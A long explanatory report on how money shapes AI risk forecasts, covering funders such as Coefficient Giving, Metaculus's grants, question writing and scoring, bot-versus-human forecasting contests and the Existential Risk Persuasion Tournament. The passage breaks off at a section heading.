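# Who Pays for Forecasts about AI Risk and How Funding Shapes the Questions

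## How AI risk forecasts are produced and paid for

An AI risk forecast is a probability someone assigns to a harmful event involving artificial intelligence, such as a large cyberattack, an engineered pandemic or human extinction. Journalists quote these forecasts, officials read them, and donors use them to decide what to fund. The forecasts come from betting markets, forecasting tournaments, surveys of experts and the companies that build AI. Producing them costs money, and whoever provides it usually has some say over the questions, the dates they refer to and who answers them.

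### Three choices before the first answer

*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), an announcement from the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting, gives two very different estimates of catastrophic risk from AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, puts the risk that humanity dies out over the coming decades at 25%, in the Institute's paraphrase. A group of experts gave an AI-related catastrophe a 2% chance by 2050 and a 0.3% chance by 2030.

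One difference between the two estimates is that one is for extinction and the other is for catastrophe. Extinction is a narrower event, so experts who give catastrophe a 2% chance should give extinction less, and comparing estimates of the same event would widen the gap. Whoever writes a question about catastrophe also has to decide how many deaths count as one and how much AI must have contributed to them.

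Forecasts also differ in horizon, the time between a forecast and the date its question resolves. The experts' estimate rises from 0.3% to 2% when the end date moves from 2030 to 2050. A sponsor who asked only about risk by 2030 would record 15% of the risk that the same experts see by 2050.

The forecasts also differ in who makes them. Amodei sees unreleased AI systems and runs a company that sells AI, while the experts answered as members of a research panel. For the Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), a group of AI models forecasts catastrophes every week.

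### Four ways of paying

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and observers read the price as a probability. A contract that pays $1 and trades at 10 cents implies a chance of about 10%. One trader's gain is another's loss, so well-informed people have little reason to trade unless somebody is willing to lose money to them. In sports markets, casual bettors supply that money. On an obscure question about AI safety, a sponsor may have to supply it as a subsidy that informed traders can win. The subsidy also adds liquidity, meaning that people can trade more without moving the price far. The sponsor gets an informative price, while traders tie up their money until the question resolves and earn a profit only if they were right where others were wrong.

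Dan Schwarz argues in the magazine Asterisk (2026) that the commercial exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket host AI questions to serve bettors, and that those questions are of little use to anyone with a decision to make. Schwarz built Google's current internal prediction market and later worked as chief technology officer of the forecasting site Metaculus.

Forecasting tournaments rely mostly on grants. In a tournament, many people answer the same questions, which have written rules for deciding the answers, and the organizers rank participants by accuracy. Coefficient Giving, the foundation called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has been a large funder. According to its *Request for Proposals* for AI forecasting tools, the foundation wanted forecasts to be accurate and also relevant, meaning that they bear on high-stakes decisions and could guide action. A candidate's chance of winning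 an election is a poor question by that standard, because most people wouldn't know what to do differently if it rose from 45% to 60%. The foundation closed its dedicated Forecasting Fund on March 30, 2026, but still makes key forecasting grants through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI.

Tournament participants earn little. The fall 2026 Metaculus Cup, which Metaculus (2026) scheduled from August 28 to January 1, offers $5,000 in total prizes. Sponsors who want forecasts sooner can hire superforecasters, generalists picked for their accuracy in earlier tournaments. The blogger Scott Alexander says such a team costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks (Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*). *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, a post on a forum for effective altruists (donors who try to do the most good per dollar), roughly estimates that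 the movement has spent about $100 million on forecasting. The writer, once the top-ranked forecaster on the play-money site Manifold, complains that most of the money went to platforms and tools, and very little to forecasting teams or subsidies for markets on important questions.

AI companies pay both their own employees and outside contractors to forecast. Their safety policies set capability thresholds, levels of AI ability at which the company must have stronger safeguards in place, and managers want to know when the next model will reach one. The employees are salaried, and many own shares in the firm. The company decides how much of this work the public sees. In the discussion under *Forecasting is way overrated*, the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that the institute advises leading AI companies and government agencies, but that because of confidentiality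 it has shared the details of its impact mainly with its funders.

Expert surveys are the cheapest of the four to run. A university group or nonprofit, usually funded by a grant, writes to hundreds or thousands of researchers and reports the median answer. The funder wants a statement of what the field believes that officials and journalists will cite. Respondents typically get a flat payment or nothing, whether they think hard or guess. Many researchers never reply, which can cause non-response bias if their views differ from those of the people who do.

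### Resolution and scoring

Each question in a tournament needs a resolution, the decision under its written rules on what the answer turned out to be. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multi-Year Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues reproduce training material that warned forecasters how strict resolution can be. It gave an imaginary case in which the Saudi monarchy collapsed on March 2 but the question ended on March 1. People who had thought collapse likely would score badly, and people who had dismissed it would score well.

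The score comes from a scoring rule, a formula that grades probabilities against outcomes. Most tournaments use the Brier score, which weather forecasters used first. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 10% forecast of a serious AI-enabled attack on a power grid within a year scores (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 if the attack happens and (0.10 − 0)² = 0.01 if it does not. Some tournaments add the squared difference for the opposite outcome, which doubles these scores to 1.62 and 0.02. Moore and colleagues use that version, so an 80% forecast for something that never happens scores 1.28 in their paper instead of 0.64.

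The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. A forecaster who believes an event has a 10% chance and says so can expect a score of 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.090. Saying 25% to raise the alarm worsens the expected score to 0.1125, and saying 2% to sound calm worsens it to 0.0964. The expected penalty for misstating a belief is the square of the difference between the believed and stated probabilities.

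Because the expected penalty for misreporting a belief is the square of the gap between the stated and believed probabilities, the incentive to report honestly is very weak at the low probabilities common in AI risk. Someone who believes the risk is 2% but reports 0.3% understates it almost sevenfold, yet worsens their expected score by only about 0.0003 points.

Forecasts about 2100 also cannot be scored until then. Someone who makes one in 2026 would wait 74 years for the result, so they cannot learn from the score or build a reputation on it, and a sponsor cannot use it to award this year's prize. If the question is about extinction and the answer turns out to be yes, nobody will be left to pay or collect. A sponsor can pay forecasters now for effort or well-argued explanations, but not for accuracy.

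Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call tournaments "misaligned" with forecasting existential risk for this reason, and propose two remedies. Organizers can ask about possible precursors that resolve sooner, such as whether AI passes a set score on a software engineering test by 2030. They would choose questions whose answers would considerably change forecasts of the distant catastrophe and bring forecasters closer to agreement. Organizers can also use reciprocal scoring, in which they randomly assign accurate forecasters to separate teams and grade each team on how well it predicts the other team's median answer. Forecasters then get feedback within days, even on a question about the next 25 years.

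Reciprocal scoring measures only agreement among good forecasters. Karger and colleagues, whose work was funded by members of the charity Founders Pledge, acknowledge that two teams may agree because they share a misconception. The method also makes the choice of participants matter more, because the people a sponsor recruits supply both the answers and the standard for judging them.

### How intelligence money shaped the method

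Much of this system dates from Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), a US government-funded program of forecasting tournaments that IARPA, the research arm of the American intelligence agencies, ran from 2011 to 2015. IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)* page gives the goal as making intelligence forecasts more accurate, precise and timely by combining many analysts' judgments. Five research teams recruited thousands of volunteers and sent daily forecasts to an independent evaluator, according to a government case study, *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*. Every team answered the same questions, as *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021) notes, so IARPA could compare them directly. After the second year, IARPA funded only the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock led at the University of Pennsylvania, according to Luckbox's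 *The Superforecasters*. By then the project was beating the benchmark, a simple average of a control group's forecasts, by about 70%.

Superforecasters came out of this project. At the end of each year, it put the top 2% of its forecasters together in teams. If their success had been luck, they would have slipped back toward the average the following year. Instead, they stayed ahead over hundreds of questions, according to *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019).

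Volunteers who answered at least 30 questions in a year received $250, and those who returned for the second year got another $100. These payments do not explain the effort they put in. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) recalled that the project could not pay for accuracy, so superforecasters earned the same as everyone else and competed for status, including a place on a public leaderboard. IARPA later offered $250,000 in prizes for performance in a public contest, IARPA's *Geopolitical Forecasting [GF] Challenge 2*.

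The sponsor's influence is easiest to see in the questions. Intelligence staff wrote them at first, then passed the job to political scientists on Tetlock's team in the third year. Forecasters had to predict, for example, whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before January 2012 and whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear weapon by April. Moore and colleagues report that the questions stayed open for between 1 and 549 days, with an average of 114. In training for the second season, forecasters were told to expect problems reaching "rarely beyond a year."

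Intelligence funding explains the questions' subject matter better than their short horizons, because any sponsor that wanted measurable gains in accuracy from a four-year program would have needed questions that closed quickly. Tetlock described this as a trade-off between rigor and relevance. Policymakers care about Vladimir Putin's intentions or the stability of the eurozone, but a tournament can only score smaller questions, such as the yield on Spanish bonds. He said some critics compare this to a drunk looking for his keys under the streetlamp because the light is better there.

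A superforecaster's record rests mostly on questions that lasted months, and in the latest year Tetlock described, things stayed as they were about 70% of the time. People who do well on such questions may have learned to lean on base rates, the frequency of similar events in the past. That habit is sound for predicting whether a president will resign but more debatable for a technology without close precedent, and no tournament has run long enough to test it on a question about 2100. The same evidence is missing for AI systems that make forecasts. Alexander reports that they now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, and says the next task is to find out how that success declines on other kinds.

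### How money could bias a forecast

A payer could bias the picture that forecasts give by choosing the questions, by choosing the people or by changing what those people say.

Coefficient Giving says its Forecasting Fund has supported tournaments on questions relevant to the foundation's other focus areas. Under its earlier name, Open Philanthropy, it noted that its forecasting team sat within the Global Catastrophic Risks portfolio but was also open to projects on global health. A foundation can legitimately pay for answers it can use. But if one kind of future attracts dozens of carefully worded questions and another attracts none, the overall impression can be lopsided even when every answer is honest. AI forecasters may make the choice of questions matter more, because once forecasts are cheap to produce, most of the sponsor's influence lies in deciding what to ask.

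Who takes part can change a forecast just as much, even when everyone involved is sincere. The ACE volunteers came through professional societies, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth. They were 83% male and 78% American, with an average age of 35, and nearly two-thirds had postgraduate training. A betting exchange draws people with spare money and a willingness to take risks, and a company that polls its own staff hears from people who chose to work there. Researchers can check for this effect by asking groups recruited in different ways the same question, with the same wording and end date. If the answers differ, researchers must still work out whether one group knows more or the groups just started from different beliefs.

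Funding would change the answers if forecasters reported something other than what they believe, or came to believe what suits the payer. Forecasters do have an incentive to misreport. At Tetlock's 2015 class, the political scientist Robert Axelrod pointed out that an analyst who says 100% and is right becomes the person everyone consults. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman added that someone who believes 95% may do best to say 100%. That exaggeration worsens the score by an average of 0.0025 points on the simple Brier scale, which a promotion would easily outweigh.

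It is hard to show that funding has changed a forecaster's answers. The best evidence would be the same person's answers to the same question under different funders, which ordinary forecasting data never contain. Comparing a lab's employees with outsiders does not isolate the effect of funding, because people who already expect powerful AI soon are more likely to apply to a lab, and people who already fear it are more likely to seek a safety grant. Outcomes would eventually expose a forecaster who consistently skewed answers to short-term questions, but there are no outcomes yet for questions about 2100. Researchers could randomly tell some forecasters that the sponsor is an AI company and others that it is a safety charity. This experiment would detect a reaction to the sponsor's name, but probably not the more gradual influence of a salary, a shareholding or a grant that comes up for renewal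 next year.

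## Metaculus and the foundation that funded it

Metaculus is a forecasting website where anyone can register and put probabilities on future events. The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin founded it, and it went online in 2016. Metaculus notes in its FAQ that Aguirre also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the safety of AI and other powerful technologies. The site belongs to a public benefit corporation, a company that can make a profit but has committed to a public purpose. Most of its forecasters are unpaid. Its best-documented funder is Coefficient Giving, which has awarded it almost $11.9 million since 2019.

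### A grant program that grew out of AI governance

Coefficient Giving funded forecasting through its AI governance team for several years before creating a program for it. Tereick's *New Grantmaking Program* (2024) announced in February 2024 that the foundation, then called Open Philanthropy, had made forecasting a separate focus area with two full-time employees. Benjamin Tereick, who led the new team, had previously worked on forecasts of existential risk at the Global Priorities Institute. The other employee, Javier Prieto, came from the AI governance team. Given their backgrounds, the program would probably have leaned toward AI even if the foundation hadn't asked it to.

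Tereick wanted to fund work that would get decision-makers to use forecasts, and work that would produce accurate forecasts on questions that could plausibly change what they do. The team did not yet know which projects were most promising and expected to try several approaches. Coefficient Giving later wrote that its Forecasting Fund had given particular attention to fields like AI and biotechnology, "where errors in judgment could lead to disastrous outcomes." Besides tournaments, the fund paid for forecasting platforms, research on methods, and projects that promoted forecasting for high-stakes decisions.

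Metaculus was one of several large recipients. A reader commenting on the forum copy of the announcement, Tereick's *New Open Philanthropy Grantmaking Program* (2024), listed some of the largest grants up to then, including nearly $8 million over two years for a University of Maryland laboratory to develop two forecasting platforms for policymakers and $6.3 million over three years for the Forecasting Research Institute. Another forum commenter put the fund's total for 2025, its last full year, at $15.9 million. Berger's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025) describes Good Ventures, the philanthropy of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, as the foundation's main funder.

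### What the grants paid for

In mid-2025 the grants database of Open Philanthropy listed five awards to Metaculus.

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $100,000 | A tournament on the future of machine learning |
| May 2022 | $5,500,000 | Improving the platform and its services |
| April 2023 | $3,000,000 | Improving the platform |
| April 2024 | $2,750,000 | Improving the platform |
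| By mid-2025 | $532,400 | Tournaments comparing language models with people |

About 95% of this money went to the platform in general and 5% to particular tournaments, so the foundation mostly wasn't paying for answers to questions it had chosen. Still, Open Philanthropy expected the $5.5 million grant to help people plan for "extreme risks from AI and synthetic pathogens." Two years later, Open Philanthropy's *Metaculus — Platform Development (2024)* (2024) gave the aim as more accurate forecasts in fields where the foundation works, such as AI and biosecurity.

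A general grant gives the funder less control over questions than a contract for a tournament. Better software helps someone forecasting influenza as much as someone forecasting AI. But the three platform grants came about a year apart, and a company hoping for another has a reason to host questions its funder will find useful. It is hard to tell how much this mattered. One of the founders was already working on AI safety, so Metaculus would probably have asked many questions about AI even without the grants.

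Some Metaculus questions can be traced to advice given to the foundation. Arb Research, a consultancy, compiled a *Long List of AI Questions* and recommended that Open Philanthropy use them in forecasting and research projects. Metaculus then turned some of them into a series called Future of AI, with questions about frontier models, the safety teams at AI labs and the EU's AI Act. Arb's researchers had also sorted their best questions by whether a tournament could handle them, a division they described as fairly arbitrary. They thought fewer questions would suit Metaculus, which insists on rigorous wording, than Manifold, which allows almost anything. The list therefore reflected what the researchers thought a major funder should want to know, and Metaculus's format then excluded part of it.

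The foundation also tried to increase the supply of questions. In May 2025 it gave the forecasting company FutureSearch $356,000 for research on writing them automatically. The grant description in Longterm Wiki's *FutureSearch — Forecasting Question Automation* calls question writing a key bottleneck to wider use of forecasting tools.

### Who writes the questions

Metaculus employees write many of the questions, and any registered user can propose others. Users elect volunteer Community Moderators, who review the proposals. The moderators usually decide within a week or two and send back drafts that need work, according to Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*. The site's main subjects are science, technology, artificial intelligence, health, geopolitics, effective altruism and forecasts of events at least ten years away. The inclusion of effective altruism could reflect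 the site's users as easily as its funder, since many keen forecasters have close ties to the movement, as does Coefficient Giving.

Some of Metaculus's rules for questions matter a great deal for AI risk. Questions have to pass what it calls the clairvoyance test, which means that someone who could see the future should be able to say definitively whether the event happened. One example that has trouble passing is "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" Many people who worry about AI would like to know the answer, but there is no agreed way to tell such a goal from one the creators supplied. Metaculus advises question writers to replace a question like this with several specific ones. For a question about American decline, it suggests asking about GDP rankings, the dollar's reserve status and the national debt.

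Metaculus also discourages questions that could give someone a motive to do harm, and tries to avoid publishing information that would help an attacker. A detailed question about an AI-assisted bioweapon could conflict with both rules regardless of who funded the question, although moderators can make exceptions to the first when the public interest is clear.

Only Metaculus's administrators can resolve questions, and the site rejects any that would take them more than about 15 minutes, unless the question seems important enough to justify the work. This rule favors events that a reliable source will report in a single number or headline. An investigator could need months to establish whether an AI system contributed substantially to a disaster. A sponsor can pay for that work, which a volunteer who proposes a question usually can't afford.

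Sylvain Chevalier, writing about Metaculus's plans, said that trustworthy and understandable forecasts are of little use if they answer the wrong questions, and that finding the right ones means working closely with the people who need the answers. One of the company's experiments is a forecasting index, which combines forecasts on narrower questions to address a broad one like "Will we be ready for AGI in 2030?" The index's designer gives each forecast a weight and decides whether a higher forecast should raise or lower the total (Metaculus, 2025). This makes it possible to ask about something as vague as readiness, but two designers could reach different verdicts from the same forecasts by choosing different weights.

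### Who answers, and who gets paid

Metaculus combines ordinary users' answers into a Community Prediction, a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. These users earn points and a place in the rankings, and in tournaments they can also win money. Metaculus divides the prize pool by performance, so people who answer more questions, and answer them more accurately, get a larger share. Many questions are not part of a tournament and offer no prize.

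Metaculus also sells organizations the services of its Pro Forecasters, whom it selects for their records on the site. It gives the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) as an example. During the 2024–25 respiratory disease season, eight Pro Forecasters predicted its course, explained their reasoning, and updated their forecasts as threats such as bird flu and measles emerged. The CDC received monthly reports. Paying clients get steady attention and written reasoning, which a site cannot demand from volunteers.

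Paid AI forecasting is a small field. Metaculus profiles three of its professional forecasters, and all three have worked on AI questions. One used to be a research fellow at Coefficient Giving, which funds Metaculus, on a team within its catastrophic risk program. Another co-founded a think tank on AI policy. Their experience may well make them better forecasters, but those who have worked for the funder probably also share some of its assumptions about which risks deserve attention.

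Other clients and partners have included the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, the charity evaluator GiveWell and Bright Line Watch, a group of academics who monitor American democracy. Organizations can sponsor a tournament or set up a private copy of the Metaculus platform for their employees. AI developers can order custom evaluations of their models, in which Metaculus writes and resolves the questions and scores the answers. The service pages list no prices, so they do not show how this income compares with the grants.

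### A crowded contest and an almost empty question

The contest Metaculus ran for Bridgewater in 2025 shows how much attention a sponsor can attract. Metaculus wrote 46 questions on the fund's strategic topics, and 3,348 people made 161,020 predictions over two months. The prize pool was $25,000, or about $7.50 per participant. The chance of a job may have been a bigger draw, because Bridgewater uses the contest to find recruits and has hired some of the top competitors.

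Metaculus' *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system has reached* (2025) is a question about when the company will first report that a system has reached Level 4 or Level 5 for AI research and development. These capability thresholds in Anthropic's safety policy concern how much of the work of improving AI an AI can do. A stored copy of the page shows two forecasters and no comments. Their combined forecast was August 14, 2027 for Level 4 and February 22, 2028 for Level 5. Although the dates are given to the day, either forecaster could have moved them a long way. A companion question on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, Metaculus' *Date that Anthropic reports an AI reached CBRN level 4* (2025), had three forecasters.

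The two cases differ in several ways besides money, so they are weak evidence that people forecast on what hedge funds pay for and neglect AI risk. The threshold question opened on July 2, 2025, and the stored copy may date from soon afterward, before many people had seen the question. It came from one of the site's volunteer-run Communities. Communities make it easier to publish questions, and Metaculus leaves most of them out of its main sidebar. The question also stays open until 2041, so forecasters who want to build a record can do so faster on other questions.

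Prizes don't guarantee high participation either. Eli Lifland, an AI forecaster, commented under Tereick's announcement that an earlier Metaculus tournament on AI had attracted few participants and hadn't been much fun. Lifland thought that forecasts to inform AI companies' safety policies were among the more promising things a funder could support, and the threshold question is an attempt to produce such forecasts. The best way to measure the effect of a prize would be to offer one on a random half of a set of similar questions.

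Money seems to consistently shorten forecasting horizons. The Bridgewater contest lasted two months, and the CDC wanted forecasts for a single season. The current Metaculus Cup releases new topical questions every week and pays out after about four months. Metaculus also hosts questions about the distant future, and the foundation's general grants helped maintain the site. But people mostly answer those questions for free.

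### Buying questions about benchmark scores

A funder who wants to reward accurate forecasts about AI can ask about benchmarks, which are standard tests of what AI models can do. Benchmarks produce numerical scores that developers publish quickly, so a question can close within a year. Open Philanthropy paid $121,124 to Hypermind, a company that runs forecasting contests, to work with Metaculus on a tournament about AI development. The questions covered benchmarks, computer hardware, research trends and economic effects.

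A Berkeley professor commissioned a similar contest from Hypermind in 2021. Forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks on June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. The benchmarks included MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with subjects from high school to professional level. Forecasters expected the best MATH score in mid-2022 to be 12.7%, but it was 50.3%.

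Hypermind's forecasters also did badly the following year. In July 2022 their median forecast for the best MMLU score in June 2023 was 72.5%. OpenAI's GPT-4 reached 86.4%, far outside the range they had considered likely. The Metaculus crowd did much better on the same questions, and the professor judged it well calibrated and slightly more accurate than his own forecasts. That comparison covers only two benchmarks in one year, so it is weak evidence that one platform's forecasters are better than another's.

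Even questions this concrete can cause arguments. In the summer of 2023, a reader pointed out that a version of GPT-4 that could run code had scored 84.3% on MATH. Another participant said that using code was like bringing a calculator into an exam that bans them, and that a comment on Metaculus in early 2022 had ruled it out. The person who wrote the Metaculus question saw nothing in its text that excluded the result. If the rule was missing from the question, a forecaster who followed it and predicted the best score without tools could have lost points.

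The contest was valuable because it showed within a year that forecasters had badly underestimated the speed of AI progress, but its relevance to risk is less clear. The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute has said that in the institute's research, progress on such benchmarks did little to explain why people disagreed about AI's impact. Two people can agree that a model will score 90% on an exam and still disagree about whether it will be dangerous. Funders who pay for questions that are easy to check may therefore leave the main disagreement unresolved.

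### Contests between bots and people

The foundation's $532,400 award was for tournaments that compare large language models with human forecasters. The award came out of a call for projects that test AI agents on consequential real-world tasks, and the foundation classified it under risks from advanced AI, according to Open Philanthropy's *Metaculus Forecasting Tournaments*. Metaculus began running such tournaments in the third quarter of 2024. Entrants build bots that use language models to research and forecast questions without human help. Metaculus then compares a team of the best bots with a team of professional forecasters on the same questions.

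The gap between bots and professional forecasters has nearly closed. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a head-to-head score in which zero means the two teams did equally well and negative numbers mean the bots did worse. The bots scored −11.3 in the first contest, −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The summer score is too close to zero to distinguish from chance. People still took the top four places in the individual ranking. The score also depends heavily on which bots are on the team. The ten best bots almost matched the professionals, but a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

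AI companies help pay for these contests. Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* (2026) offered $58,000 in prizes and free use of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. For the summer contest, Metaculus (2026) helped cover entrants' costs with donations from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. All three companies benefit if bots that use their models do well, and the donations make it cheaper to enter with those models than with a competitor's. The donations would do little to change the scores, since the questions resolve on real events and the professionals answer them too. Entrants have good reason to choose leading models anyway, because Metaculus found that the choice of model was the main difference between strong and weak bots in the first year of contests.

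In these contests, the sponsors are mainly paying to find out how well the bots forecast, and the answers to individual questions are a by-product. Bridgewater's contest is similar, because the fund wanted to identify talented people. A sponsor with that aim needs many questions that resolve soon and separate good forecasters from bad ones, more than it needs questions whose answers would change a decision.

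The results could nevertheless change who answers questions about AI risk. Alexander complains that Metaculus and prediction markets cover only a small sample of questions of general interest. An organization that can get a good forecast from a bot doesn't need to persuade thousands of volunteers to answer its question. It could put the threshold question to a hundred bots in an afternoon, although nobody has yet shown that bots are accurate on questions that take 15 years to resolve.

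### The end of the Forecasting Fund

In its last call for proposals, the Forecasting Fund offered to support AI tools for forecasting and sound reasoning. Coefficient Giving planned to spend $8 million to $10 million and expected typical grants of $100,000 to $1 million. It was most interested in decisions about global catastrophic risks but expected only a minority of projects to address them directly. Applications closed in early February 2026. On February 25, the foundation announced that it was winding down the fund and would probably support fewer projects than planned.

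Coefficient Giving gave no reason in its notices for the closure, which took effect on March 30. Key forecasting grants now come from other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI. For AI forecasting, this is close to the arrangement before 2024, in which the AI governance team handled the grants.

The change could affect which questions get asked more than the closure of a single fund would suggest. A dedicated forecasting fund can support a better method largely regardless of whether people apply it to pandemics, elections or AI. Staff at an AI fund have to compare a forecasting project with other ways of making AI go well, such as technical research or policy work. That favors forecasts that help with decisions about AI, and it may be harder for a general-purpose platform like Metaculus to qualify. There is no record yet of what the new arrangement has paid for, so this is a prediction.

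### The dispute over charity money

People doubted these grants before the fund closed. When the foundation announced the program in 2024, the most popular reply on the effective altruism forum came from a reader who had yet to see a robust case that forecasting was a good use of charitable funds. Lifland wrote that Metaculus and INFER, another platform the foundation had funded, seemed "underwhelming on publicly observable impact per dollar." Lifland allowed that private influence on decision-makers might make up for this, but was skeptical. Lifland, who had been a keen user of Metaculus, also wondered whether such sites were worth the time people spent on them.

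The argument resumed in April 2026, when a former top-ranked forecaster on Manifold published a post calling on the movement to stop funding forecasting. The writer had kept the post in draft for three years and was glad to see the fund close. The writer's main complaint is that forecasting is a tool in search of a problem, because its supporters ask how forecasts could improve decisions instead of starting with a decision that is going badly and asking what would help. The writer compares this to the enthusiasm for blockchain.

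The post's writer also could find no case in which a forecast had led to a demonstrably better decision on something that mattered. Other causes that effective altruists support have comparable successes, including hens freed from cages, lives saved from malaria, and AI laws that have passed or come close. The writer argues that donors who make risky bets in the hope of a few large successes should stop when the successes don't arrive, and thinks these donors keep funding forecasting because it is fun. It lets people be right when others are wrong, and correcting a market from 57% to 53% feels like a contribution to human knowledge.

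The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute replied at length and agreed with some of this. They said that impact had fallen far short of what they had hoped for. They also said that both experts and superforecasters had often underestimated AI progress, and that identifying forecasters people should trust would be more useful than continuing to document these underestimates. The chief executive was uncertain whether forecasting research would have enough impact in the future.

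The defense rested mainly on the institute's confidential work for AI companies and governments, which the chief executive said had informed companies' decisions about their safety policies. The example the institute could discuss most openly was a decision by Coefficient Giving. Forecasters in an earlier tournament had predicted that AI would soon reach the top scores on most existing benchmarks, and the foundation told the institute that this prediction had contributed to its decision to fund better benchmarks. But the foundation was the institute's own funder and was already interested in both forecasting and AI, so the example is little evidence of whether forecasts can persuade anyone else.

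The two sides also disagreed about what to compare forecasting with. The chief executive proposed comparing it with think tanks and public data projects such as Our World in Data, whose benefits are spread widely and hard to measure. By that standard, citations count as evidence, and the institute could point to citations in the International AI Safety Report and several major newspapers. The critic asked how many people or animals the same money could help. A funder who accepted every fact in the exchange could still decide either way, depending on which comparison seemed fair.

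Another commenter said the defense would have little substance without its arguments about AI, and suggested judging forecasting as a branch of AI safety. The chief executive broadly agreed, saying that most of the institute's funding had gone to projects about AI or to automating forecasts, so it made sense to compare this work with other AI grants. Coefficient Giving had in effect just done this by moving forecasting grants to its AI fund. One supporter of the move expected it to make forecasting grants more useful, because they would presumably have to meet the same criteria as the fund's other grants.

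Most of the main participants declared an interest. The critic had made a mid-five-figure sum on real-money prediction markets, partly from bets on AI, and said they would gain status if forecasting were well regarded. The chief executive's job depends on forecasting grants, and the critic replied that people in that position should assume they overrate the field. Another defender of forecasting had a job application pending at the institute. A contributor from the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of research results, was unpaid but had chosen to work on forecasting. That contributor knew of organizations interested in forecasts with combined annual budgets of more than $100 billion, but expected the vast majority of interested organizations to do nothing substantive with them.

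These declarations help readers judge the arguments, but they don't show whether the forecasts had any impact. The funders who have seen the institute's confidential case studies have their own past decisions to defend. An outside reviewer with access to those case studies could check whether the forecasts changed any decisions and whether those decisions turned out better as a result.

The critic also thought the grants had gone to the wrong things, and said that Metaculus continued to receive millions of dollars a year. That is accurate for 2022 to 2024, but the foundation's mid-2025 list includes no platform grant after April 2024. The critic predicted that, despite the fund's closure, Coefficient Giving would give at least $5 million for forecasting in 2026 or 2027.

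## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 people in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament estimated the chances that AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other dangers would kill much or all of humanity, then tried to change one another's minds. The tournament asked about dates as late as 2100, while the contests that Metaculus and Hypermind ran for sponsors mostly asked about events a few months or years away. Its organizers therefore needed a way to reward answers that nobody could check in time.

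Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago who helped run the tournament, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he and Philip Tetlock applied for a grant in the summer of 2021 (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *#200*). At the time, people who wanted a number for extinction risk often cited the philosopher Toby Ord's table of personal estimates in *The Precipice*. Karger and Tetlock wanted several hundred people to answer the same carefully defined questions.

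### The funders and the questions

Open Philanthropy is the best-documented funder. In October 2021 it supported planning work by Tetlock. It later gave $6.3 million to the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded. The money was for a new forecasting platform and tests of forecasting techniques, according to the grant text in Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute — Science of Forecasting*. The aim was to improve public policy and reduce existential risk. The organizers refer to their funders in the plural, so Open Philanthropy was probably not the only one.

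Those funders changed the questions in at least one case. They were concerned about information hazards, meaning information that could help someone do harm, so the organizers left a question about pathogens out of the main tournament. The organizers asked about engineered and natural pathogens in a one-off survey afterward, and participants never debated the question in their teams. There is no sign that the funders wanted a particular answer.

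The organizers spent about six months on definitions. For AI to count as causing extinction, it had to wipe out humanity or reduce the population below 5,000. A catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of the world's people within five years. Neither definition covers a future in which most people survive but permanently lose control to AI, which many people who worry about AI would call an existential catastrophe. A member of the institute's team who was not there when the questions were set guessed that the organizers had based them on deaths because deaths are easier to define.

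That choice probably lowered the extinction forecasts. Several teams argued that killing nearly everyone would be extremely hard, because an AI would have little reason to hunt down people on small islands or in remote villages. That argument applies much less to a question about losing control.

### Experts and superforecasters

To find experts, the organizers contacted groups working on existential risk, university departments and company laboratories, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. About 500 people applied. Two analysts judged each applicant's expertise from publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. Of the 80 experts selected, 32 specialized in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear weapons and 9 in climate change, while 15 studied long-run risks in general. AI experts were the largest group because the tournament had more questions about AI than about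 any other subject. The remaining 89 participants were superforecasters.

About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to the institute's 2023 report on the tournament. In the previous year, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters.

Karger calls the experts a convenience sample of people who were willing to spend four months forecasting. He told Rodriguez and Harris that recruitment had been somewhat ad hoc and that the experts may have been younger than most people would expect. He would have preferred to draw from a defined list of specialists, the way the AI Impacts survey starts with published AI researchers.

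About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, for whom long forecasting contests were already a hobby. Karger thinks the people who left would have changed their forecasts little, so he still trusts the final figures. But the AI experts' median came from at most 32 people, so a few different recruits could have moved it.

### Four rounds

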